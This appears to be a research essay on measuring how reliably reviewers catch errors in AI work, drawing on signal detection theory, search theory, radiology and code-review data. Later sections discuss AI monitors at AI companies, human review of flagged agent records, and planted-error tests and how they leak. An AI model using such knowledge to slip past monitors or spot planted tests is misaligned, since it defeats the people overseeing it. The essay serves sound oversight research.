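In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for applying signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. Laws and ethical guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces risk, and Langer et al. argue that this requires overseers to detect errors reliably. Their definition of error includes unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An overseer may fail because of low sensitivity or reluctance to report apparent errors, and they expect features of the task, the AI system and the person to affect both.

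*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares ways of giving people AI advice and argues that equal accuracy can hide a difference in their criterion, the amount of evidence they require. Tools that recommend an answer shifted the criterion, while tools that help people examine hypotheses left it close to what it was without AI.

A reviewer's knowledge probably affects sensitivity. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people checking an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. They also reanalysed data from earlier work that had been more optimistic about simple oversight methods. The participants in that earlier work probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. If an organisation switches to a better AI system, its reviewers' d′ might therefore fall, because the remaining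 errors are the ones they know least about.

Unfairness is harder to fit into the theory than inaccuracy. To count hits and false alarms, someone must first sort the outputs into faulty and sound. Facts can often settle whether an output is inaccurate, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard for judging whether it is unfair.

The choice of standard can change the result a lot. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 shortlists of job applicants and flags 30 as unfair. By one standard, 20 of the shortlists are unfair and the reviewer flagged 16 of them, a hit rate of 80%. By another, 40 are unfair and the reviewer flagged 18, a hit rate of 45%. The reviewer's decisions are the same in both cases, but d′, which is supposed to describe the reviewer's ability, falls from 1.78 to 0.72.

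The law may not settle which standard applies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including oversight of fundamental rights. If the company that builds a hiring system defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, it is unclear whether an overseer at the company using it would have to accept that definition. If not, the two companies could report very different detection probabilities for the same reviews.

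Some unfairness also becomes visible only across many outputs. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of something overseers monitor this way. Each rejected application might look reasonable even if the system rejects one group far too often. A reviewer who inspects applications one at a time would have almost no chance of detecting this kind of error, however carefully they read. An organisation could reasonably leave unfairness out of its main figure and report it separately, along with the standard it used.

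### When errors are rare

Prevalence, the share of items in the queue that contain an error, is an especially well-studied feature of the task. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like X-rays of airport baggage. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

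Fleck and Mitroff found much the same when they asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Ten couldn't change their answers. They missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and these rates did not differ statistically significantly. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit.

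An undo button would solve the problem if hasty key presses explained most misses. But people in this experiment took less than three seconds per image on average, so hasty presses were probably more common than in most reviews. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts by other researchers to remove the effect. It persisted when people had to wait before answering, when they saw half of the objects at a time, and when an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. Adding a second reader had mixed results.

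The effect also occurs in slower, professional work. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it would affect radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, citing a 2003 study that found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists reviewed all 100 cases together, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

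Researchers have mostly found that making targets rarer changes people's criterion and not their sensitivity (d′). In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010), people's criterion rose as targets became rarer, while d′ stayed the same. They also decided sooner that nothing was there. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed that prevalence affects two thresholds: how suspicious an object must look before a person reports it, and how long the person searches before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews evidence consistent with the effect on search time, since searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

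*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. The average criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The average difference in sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

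The true shift in criterion may be smaller than reported. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because studies that found little were less likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, because the others did not report enough data. Not every study finds that sensitivity stays constant. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports lower sensitivity when targets were rarer, although the change was very small compared with the change in criterion.

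In the combined data, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, plausibly because most feedback confirms that nothing was there when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% or 20% of images had a target. With feedback, people missed more targets at 20%. A second group that got no feedback did not reliably miss more, but had more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected that they were overlooking targets.

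The effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found it after telling people that targets would be rare. The radiologists in the hospital also missed more cancers when cancers were rare, although they got no immediate feedback. People who review AI work often get little feedback on what they approve, since an escaped error may surface months later or never. If they know from experience or published benchmarks that an AI system is usually right, they may similarly become reluctant to flag.

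Reviewers may also be more likely to miss rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer who catches typos every day could easily miss the one act of sabotage in a year, so a hit rate averaged over all errors might greatly overstate how often reviewers catch the rarest kind.

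### Detection probability as AI improves

Weighted coverage doesn't depend on how often the AI makes errors as long as every p stays fixed. But p falls if reviewers raise their criteria when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the balanced reviewer from the table checks all 1,000 outputs both before and after. Suppose also that the reviewer's d′ stays at 1.68 but c rises from 0 to 0.84. The hit rate then falls from 80% to 50%, and so does weighted coverage, although the reviewer and the time spent are the same.

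The organisation is still better off in this example, because escaped errors fall from 20 to 10. But the AI system made a fifth as many errors, so only 4 would have escaped if the reviewer had kept the old criterion. The other 6 escaped because the reviewer became more reluctant to flag.

This caution may be reasonable. At the midpoint between the two curves, the evidence is equally typical of faulty and sound outputs. If 2% of outputs are faulty, there are 49 sound outputs at that point for each faulty one, so flagging them is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% are faulty, that threshold falls to nine times. An organisation that considers misses extremely harmful should tell its reviewers, who might otherwise choose a criterion suited to errors of ordinary severity.

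Most of the evidence on prevalence comes from people searching images, so the size of the effect on people reading code or legal memos is uncertain. Still, a hit rate an organisation measured two AI models ago may no longer apply. A test with many errors may also overstate the everyday hit rate, since Becker and colleagues found that adding known targets made people miss fewer rare ones, apparently by making targets seem more common.

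### What shifts an AI reviewer's criterion

AI reviewers also have a criterion, and what they read alongside an output can shift it. AI agents often provide a trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken, and a detailed one might make a reviewer too trusting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on five AI models: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B.

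The models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as a low price and good food, using excerpts from real customer reviews. Each of the 19 tasks had one recommendation that met every criterion and another that violated exactly one. The evidence of the violation was always visible. Chen and colleagues showed the models either no trace, a short summary, a detailed account of each check, or a detailed account that included a claim that the criterion that the faulty recommendation violated had been rechecked. In half of the trials, they labelled each excerpt with the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgments.

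The traces didn't make the models miss errors. Without labels, the models rejected 98.6% of the faulty recommendations when they saw no trace and all of them when they saw the detailed one. But the false alarm rate, the share of sound recommendations they rejected, also rose from 39% to 60%. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change in criterion that left sensitivity intact. The hit rate clearly didn't fall, but the evidence on d′ is weaker than it looks. Without labels, the models made 285 judgments of faulty recommendations at each trace level, and with the detailed trace they got every one right. The d′ of 2.66 therefore depends on the correction for perfect scores. We would need harder errors to tell whether detailed traces affect sensitivity. A model that has read a convincing trace might still miss an error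 that isn't visible in the evidence.

The increase in false alarms varied widely across models. With the most elaborate trace instead of none, Qwen's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, MiniMax's from 53% to 75% and Gemma's from 37% to 58%. The two Claude models' rates rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points, and neither trend was statistically significant. Qwen's stated confidence was almost useless for spotting false alarms, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

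Some of these rejections seem defensible. Without labels, models couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described, and they gave this as the reason for about 60% of the false alarms. With the most elaborate trace, adding labels reduced Qwen's false alarm rate from 96% to 65% and Gemma's from 58% to 30%. Even with labels, more elaborate traces led the three open-weight models to reject sound work more often, sometimes because no customer review confirmed that a criterion was met.

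An organisation that used these models as reviewers and added detailed traces would see its weighted coverage rise from 98.6% to 100%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful false alarms are. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of the outputs were faulty, the detailed trace would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. In a queue where 5% of outputs are faulty, models with the same rates would catch 0.7 more errors per 1,000 outputs but raise about 200 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 285 times as harmful.

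## How detection depends on time per item

Reviewers who spend longer on an output usually catch more of its errors, but each additional minute probably adds less than the one before. The simplest curve with this shape is:

p(t) = a(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time per item. The ceiling, a, is the detection probability that the reviewer would approach with unlimited time. The time constant, τ (tau), is how long the reviewer takes to reach 63% of the ceiling. They reach 86% of it after 2τ and 95% after 3τ.

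Suppose a reviewer has a ceiling of 0.8 and a time constant of 5 minutes. The reviewer would catch 2.6% of errors in a ten-second approval, 51% in five minutes, 69% in ten minutes and 79% in twenty. The first five minutes add 51 percentage points, the next five add 19, and the five after that add 7.

### Where the curve comes from

The curve comes from search theory. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces this theory to a US Navy research group that looked for efficient ways to find hostile submarines during the Second World War. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, modelled a searcher who moves at random over an area. If the searcher spends effort φ per unit of area, the chance of finding a target there is 1 − e^(−φ).

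The exponential follows from assuming that a searcher who has not yet found the target always has the same small chance of finding it in the next moment. The probability of still having missed it therefore shrinks by the same proportion every minute. Random searching is wasteful because the searcher keeps crossing ground already covered. With enough effort to cover the whole area once, a random searcher misses 37% of targets, while a perfectly methodical one misses none. A reviewer who reads every line in order might therefore do better than the curve predicts.

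In Koopman's formula, the probability of detection approaches 1 with enough time, because a searcher who keeps looking eventually finds the submarine. But a reviewer can look straight at an error without recognising it, and more time may not help. In one set of errors by neuroradiologists, those who overlooked an abnormality had been reading faster (6.0 cases an hour) than those who saw it but misinterpreted it (5.0). Extra time would presumably help more with overlooked errors, while misinterpretation depends more on knowledge, which determines the highest probability of detection a reviewer can reach.

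Since φ is effort per unit of area, the equivalent for a reviewer is time per line or per page. If τ is 5 minutes for a 100-line change, spending 6 minutes gives a detection probability of 0.56, compared with 0.15 for a 600-line change. Time per item is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the item's size.

Psychologists use a related curve for the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In a typical experiment, people have to answer as soon as they hear a signal, and the experimenter varies how long the signal takes to come. The curve describes sensitivity (d′) instead of the hit rate, and it includes an initial delay, δ (delta), during which people do no better than chance:

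d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)) for t greater than δ

Here λ (lambda) is the ceiling on sensitivity. A delay makes sense for reviewers too, because they must work out what an output is supposed to do before they can tell whether it is wrong. Because d′ leaves out the reviewer's criterion, an organisation that wants the hit rate would also need the criterion for each review length.

Either curve describes one kind of error. Suppose half of all errors have a time constant of 1 minute and the other half 20 minutes, and both have a ceiling of 1. A reviewer would catch 61% of errors in five minutes and 70% in ten, and a single curve fitted to those two results would have a ceiling of about 0.71. But in an hour the reviewer would catch 98%. An organisation that only has data on short reviews could easily conclude that reviewers can't catch some errors, when they only need more time.

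### Why average time misleads

Reading the detection probability off the curve at the average time per item overestimates the share of errors caught whenever times vary and each extra minute adds less to detection than the one before. With a = 0.8 and τ = 5 minutes, a team that spends 6 minutes on every output has a detection probability of 0.56. A team that spends 1 minute on half of its outputs and 11 minutes on the other half also averages 6 minutes, but its detection probabilities are 0.15 and 0.71, which average to 0.43.

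More lopsided times make the problem worse. If reviewers spend 2 minutes on 90% of outputs and 42 minutes on the rest, the average is still 6 minutes, but the detection probability falls to 0.32. Calculating p for each review and then averaging the results avoids the error. If only summary figures are available, the overestimate is roughly half the variance of the times multiplied by (a/τ²)e^(−t/τ), which measures how sharply the curve bends at the average time t. For the team with 1-minute and 11-minute reviews, this gives 0.12, close to the true overestimate of 0.13.

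Unequal times can still help if the longer reviews go to the riskier outputs. Koopman also studied how to divide limited search effort, and the same reasoning applies here. Reviewers catch the most errors when one more minute would be equally likely to catch an error on any output. On this curve, an output that is r times as likely as another to contain an error should get τ × ln(r) more minutes. If half of the outputs have an error rate of 7% and the other half 2%, the difference should be about 6.3 minutes. Spending 9.1 minutes on each risky output and 2.9 on each safe one catches 60% of all the errors, compared with 56% for 6 minutes on each.

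When time is very short, spending equal time on every output can catch fewer errors than skipping some, because reviewers may need time to understand an output before they can find anything. Suppose this takes 2 minutes, and reviewers have an average of 2 minutes per output. If they spend 2 minutes on each, their review coverage is 100% and they catch nothing. If they skip half and spend 4 minutes on each of the others, coverage is 50% and they catch 13% of the errors.

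### How much faster review misses

The best-known evidence on code review speed comes from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own programs and log their time and defects at every stage. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of these logs, covering 371 and 246 programs. The logs include defects found later, in compiling and testing, so researchers can calculate what share of the known defects each review removed.

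Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for the developer's ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews. These shares are probably a little high, since the logs omit defects that nobody ever found. McIntosh and colleagues classed reviews faster than this rate as hasty. The rate is demanding by current standards, since at 200 lines an hour the average pull request in Bodkin and colleagues' 2026 data, about 600 lines, would take three hours to review.

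The rate of 200 lines an hour may not be special. In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) analysed related data and found that reviews generally became more effective as they slowed down, with no obvious best rate. He also found that developers' performance differed by more than a factor of ten even when they followed the same disciplined process, and suggested setting the rate separately for each person or by weighing costs and benefits. These findings fit a smooth curve whose ceiling and time constant vary from person to person.

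Another frequently cited figure comes from SmartBear, which sells code review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is SmartBear's own account of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. It recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at once, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. According to a passage from SmartBear's longer account that the blogger Conley quotes, reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found a below-average number of defects per line in 87% of cases.

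The number of defects found per line depends on how many defects the code had, as well as on the share the reviewer caught. A reviewer who finds 5 defects in 1,000 lines has caught all of them if the code had 5, but only 10% if it had 50. Large changes often contain moved or generated code with few errors per line, which reviewers can reasonably read faster. SmartBear concluded that fast reviewers who found few defects per line were reviewing badly, but that when reviewers found few defects in code with explanatory notes from its authors, the authors had already fixed them. The company checked a sample of 300 annotated reviews before drawing the second conclusion, which the defect rate alone could not have established.

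NASA's records are less consistent. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data on 2,529 inspections, in which a group meets to go through a document or piece of code. Before 1995, inspections at NASA's recommended number of pages per hour found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 for other inspections. From 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, and the difference was not statistically significant. These are also counts of defects found, so the later material may have had fewer defects.

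An experiment with radiologists avoids this problem. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed, with the scans assigned at random. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few readers and scans, but the difference is unlikely to be due to harder scans in the double-speed group.

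### Time spent on silent defects

The most relevant evidence for AI work comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

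Each participant had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two and failed the checks in another two, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants could find these defects only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running a well-chosen test.

Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In a model that accounted for round, task position and repeated observations of the same person, the odds ratio for duration was 5.32 (95% credible interval 2.50 to 11.35). The odds of success were much higher on tasks that participants spent longer on, though the ratio is probably for a typical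 difference in duration and not for a single minute.

Participants' confidence barely distinguished good reviews from bad ones. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least for comparing one person's tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

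The time people spent on a task was a poor guide to how many of them would find its defect:

| Task | What the silent defect did | Average minutes | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Treated tags as different if only their capital letters differed | 10.1 | 50% |
| Conflicts | Merged classes that were back to back | 8.7 | 8% |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading in the file instead of its latest | 7.9 | 33% |
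| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 7.3 | 25% |
| Waitlist | Kept the first request in the file instead of the earliest | 6.4 | 45% |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 6.1 | 75% |

Only 11 or 12 people did each task with a silent defect, so these percentages are rough. Still, participants spent 41% longer on Conflicts than on Billing and resolved the defect in Conflicts about a ninth as often. A single curve of detection against time for all six tasks would be badly wrong for both.

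The share of silent defects that programmers resolved also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how participants spent their time. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required automatic checks. In 23 tasks this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 and resolved it in 26. They resolved the defect in two more tasks without targeted tests.

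Another ten minutes spent rerunning the supplied example will not reveal the defect, so the curve applies only to the way reviewers typically use their time, which can change. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do additional checking, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from choosing better things to check.

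A visible failure may also have improved participants' checking for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a reviewer's chance of catching a defect depends on what they have just seen as well as how long they look.

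### Whether longer reviews cause more detection

The gap between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes doesn't show that another five minutes of inspection would have made the failed reviews succeed. The recorded time ran until participants handed in the code, so it included fixing any defect they found. If everyone inspected the code for 5.8 minutes and fixing a defect took 5 minutes, the averages would still be 10.8 and 5.8 minutes, even if inspection time had no effect. The Personal Software Process data may have a similar problem, since developers removed defects during the review and probably counted that time as review time.

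When reviewers spend more time on difficult items, their records can make longer reviews look less effective, even though every additional minute helps. Suppose easy outputs have a time constant of 2 minutes and hard ones 20 minutes, both with a detection ceiling of 0.8. A sensible reviewer might spend 4 minutes on each easy output and 12 on each hard one, and would catch 69% of the errors in the easy outputs and 36% of those in the hard ones.

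Something like this probably happens in hospitals. One medical centre compared 564 scans that its neuroradiologists had misread with 1,019 that they had read correctly, matched by radiologist and type of scan. The misread scans had taken longer, 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8, and errors were still associated with longer times after the researchers adjusted for workload and other factors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a smaller comparison that found almost no difference for CT scans, 25.8 minutes with an error and 25.0 without. But when researchers told radiologists to read faster, in the experiment with five readers, the radiologists missed more.

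Colonoscopy has the best data on both problems. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, while withdrawing a camera from the bowel. Khader, Artoul and colleagues analysed 31,780 examinations in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (2026). Doctors found an adenoma in 7.7% of the fastest quarter of examinations and 36.5% of the slowest quarter. But the recorded time includes removing any growths, which makes successful examinations longer.

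Khader and colleagues therefore measured each doctor's usual pace using only examinations in which the doctor found no growths and took no tissue, then compared it with how often the doctor found adenomas across all examinations. Among 107 doctors, the fastest quarter found adenomas in 14.6% of their patients and the slowest quarter in 23.6%. The difference between fastest and slowest fell from almost fivefold to about 1.6-fold, and the benefit of a slower pace levelled off after about seven minutes. An organisation could similarly measure each reviewer's pace on outputs they approved without comment.

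This method compares different people, and slow reviewers may also be more careful or more skilled. It gives only one time for each person, so it can't show what happens when the same reviewer slows down.

### Estimating the curve

Assigning time limits at random solves both problems, because the outputs in each group are then equally difficult on average and finding an error can't affect the limit. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020), doctors used a timer to spend either 6 or 9 minutes withdrawing the camera from each of 1,027 patients. They found an adenoma in 27.1% of the 6-minute group and 36.6% of the 9-minute group. The gain was larger for less experienced doctors, from 23.5% to 36.8%.

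The true share of patients with adenomas was unknown, but random assignment made it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when one detection rate is divided by the other. A patient with an adenoma was therefore about 1.35 times as likely to have one found in 9 minutes as in 6.

An organisation could run the same kind of trial on its ordinary review queue by giving reviewers different time limits, verifying what they flag and comparing the rates of confirmed errors. On the curve, the ratio between the rates at two time limits depends only on τ, and a third limit would test whether the curve has the right shape. The ceiling would remain unknown, because a low ceiling and a low error rate would have the same effect on the results. The trial would also have to be large. If 5% of outputs contain an error, and a = 0.8 and τ = 5 minutes, detecting the difference between 5-minute and 15-minute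 reviews with 80% power would take about 3,000 outputs in each group.

Another colonoscopy trial measured misses by having doctors examine each section of the bowel twice in 733 people, once at a 9-minute pace and once at a 6-minute pace, in random order. Of the adenomas found in either pass, the first pass missed 14.5% when it was the slower one and 36.6% when it was the faster one. If the two passes miss adenomas independently, these figures imply detection probabilities of about 0.57 at 6 minutes and 0.77 at 9 minutes. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, since some adenomas are hard to see in either pass.

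The simple curve can't fit these two estimates exactly, because it would need a ceiling above 1. A curve with a ceiling of 1, a time constant of 4.8 minutes and an initial delay of about 2 minutes does fit. Two points can't establish a curve with three parameters, and the mismatch could be due to chance, but it is a reason to allow for a delay when estimating a reviewer's curve.

The time reviewers are assigned can also differ from the time they spend inspecting. Reviewers with a 15-minute limit may stop after 5, and those with a minimum time may just wait for it to pass. People may also work differently when they know they have to hurry. Comparing the groups as assigned gives a fair estimate of what a rule about time would achieve, which could be less than the effect of the inspection itself.

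Another option is to record when a reviewer first flags the error, instead of when the review ends. This leaves out time spent fixing the error or writing it up. Reviews that end without a flag still show that the error went unnoticed for at least that long. Suppose reviewers receive 100 outputs, each with a known error. They flag 20 within two minutes, abandon 40 others at that point, and keep reviewing the remaining 40, flagging another 10 by six minutes. The raw hit rate is 30%. But reviewers caught a quarter of the errors in the outputs they kept reviewing after two minutes, so a full six minutes on every output would catch an estimated 20% + 80% × 0.25, or 40%.

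That estimate assumes that the abandoned outputs were no harder than the rest. If reviewers gave up on the hardest ones, 40% is too high. The method also requires someone to confirm that the first flag identified the real error.

Without an experiment, an organisation can at least adjust for size and difficulty. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, modelled the number of defects found in more than 300 reviews using preparation effort and document size, so that the effect of length wasn't mistaken for an effect of effort. Difficulty is harder to measure, but if several people review the same output, a model can estimate the difficulty of each output and the ability of each reviewer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, about a dozen people attempted each silent defect, so a model can separate the effect of an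 obscure defect from that of a quick review.

Statistical adjustment doesn't remove the time that finding an error adds to a review. When Khader and colleagues compared each doctor's examinations only with others by the same doctor at the same clinic, the odds ratio per recorded minute rose from 1.14 to 1.18. The recorded time for successful examinations still included removing growths.

### Measuring inspection time from logs

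All of these methods depend on how long a person inspected an item, but most logs record something else. A review window can stay open during lunch, and a reviewer may read the code in another program. Reviewers who know their time counts could also pad it.

Some researchers infer reading time from the gaps between finished reports. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues did this in *Computed tomographic colonography* (2019) for 5,191 bowel scans read by seven radiologists. They discarded gaps of less than 5 minutes, which probably meant the radiologist had read the scan earlier, and gaps of more than 60 minutes, which probably included an interruption. Like Khader and colleagues, they measured pace only on scans reported as clear. Slower radiologists found more polyps, though the association was weak.

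Discarding short gaps would be risky for reviews of AI work. A one-minute gap before a complex scan report is implausible as a reading time in radiology, but a one-minute gap in a code review queue may well be a real review. Dropping those gaps would remove the reviews that catch the fewest errors.

Obaro and colleagues also found that even accurate times don't fully predict detection. Radiologists confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day, but in only 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At one of the two hospitals, they spent as long on the later scans as on the earlier ones. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, so ten minutes of review may catch fewer errors late in a session.

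Logs can also be wrong. Shull and Seaman found that some NASA centres had recorded the length of a meeting multiplied by the number of people in it. In their earlier analysis, inspections at the recommended page rate had found more defects in both old and recent projects. The benefit in recent projects disappeared after they corrected the times and switched to a more suitable statistical test. In about 7% of examinations in the colonoscopy data, the software couldn't confirm where the withdrawal began and typically counted almost the whole procedure as inspection. The median recorded time was 12.3 minutes in those examinations and 6.6 minutes in the others.

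In *Looks Fine to Me*, typing speed, deletions and cursor movement didn't distinguish the people who resolved a silent defect from those who missed it. The share of time without typing did differ, averaging 62% when people resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have used the pauses to read the code or think about unusual inputs, although they could have spent some of them waiting for the agent. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing gave no reliable signal.

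Many time trackers subtract idle time, which could remove the most useful part of a review. As a rough estimate from multiplying the averages in *Looks Fine to Me*, subtracting all the time without typing would leave about 4.1 minutes for the successful tasks and 3.3 minutes for the failed ones, reducing the difference between them from 5 minutes to about 0.8.

Logs are more convincing evidence that an inspection didn't happen than that it did. The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin cites a news report of a $2 million settlement after a subpoena of a radiologist's keystrokes revealed lax reading. If a reviewer opens a 600-line change and approves it ten seconds later, they can't have read it in those ten seconds. If the change stays open for an hour, the log shows only that the reviewer had time to read it.

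## Measuring detection with planted errors

An organisation can estimate p by planting known errors in the review queue and measuring the share that the reviewer flags. Logs can't provide this estimate because they don't show whether a reviewer would have noticed an error.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI developers report to governments the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested AI monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work, but they know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

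### The procedure

The first step is to build a library of errors, sorted by error class. To make each entry, somebody verifies that an output is sound, keeps a copy, and changes one thing. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a similar sequence for testing AI judgment in science: establish the answer independently, preserve a verified reference, introduce one known change, and record the time and what the checker had access to. The verification matters because a reviewer might otherwise flag a real error that nobody knew about and miss the planted one.

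A program then inserts the planted errors into the ordinary queue, choosing the reviewer and the time at random. If a manager chose, the hardest errors might go to the best reviewers or arrive on quiet days. Reviewers can know that the tests exist, as airport screeners do, but they shouldn't know which items are tests.

Tests can be hard to keep secret. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. When an outside contractor ran the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

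If an AI reviewer checks the queue first, it may remove some planted errors before they reach a person. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) prevents the equivalent problem at airports. Software that automatically clears simple X-ray images must not clear any that contain a planted threat, so the screener sees every planted threat and the hit rate measures only the screener's performance.

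Pistillo and colleagues' measure covers the whole chain, so it would reveal little about the human reviewers at the end. They report that people at Anthropic review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that its monitors flag each week. If Anthropic chose those 50 at random, only about one in 2,000 flagged planted errors would reach a person. The real share is probably higher because Anthropic filters the flags first. Even so, measuring human reviewers would take far fewer planted errors if they were put directly into the human queue.

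For each planted error, the organisation records whether the reviewer flagged that specific error and how long they had been inspecting the output when they first flagged it. The organisation can also measure the false alarm rate by mixing in outputs known to be sound.

Finally, somebody has to remove every planted error before the work is released. At airports, a planted image disappears as soon as the screener catches it, and the screener inspects the same bag again without it. Planted errors in code are more dangerous, because a reviewer who misses one may approve it for release. The safest approach is probably to automatically block code changes that contain planted errors, using a list that reviewers can't see, and to check that the number removed equals the number inserted.

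### Mills's estimate of the errors that remain

Software engineers were planting errors long before AI wrote code. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed a way to estimate how many real errors a program contains, which a testing guide from NBS, the US National Bureau of Standards, explains. Testers plant S errors in the program and then look for errors of any kind. If they find s of the planted errors and n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is:

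N = nS ÷ s

Suppose testers plant 20 errors and find 14 of them, along with 35 real errors. They found 70% of the planted errors, so the 35 real errors are probably about 70% of the total. The estimate is 35 ÷ 0.7, or 50 real errors, of which 15 remain.

The US National Academies point out that this is the same method as capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. If ecologists tag 20 fish in a lake and later catch 14 of them along with 35 untagged fish, they estimate that the lake has 50 untagged fish.

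The hit rate s ÷ S matters more for weighted coverage, but N also helps set the weights because it corrects for the errors reviewers missed.

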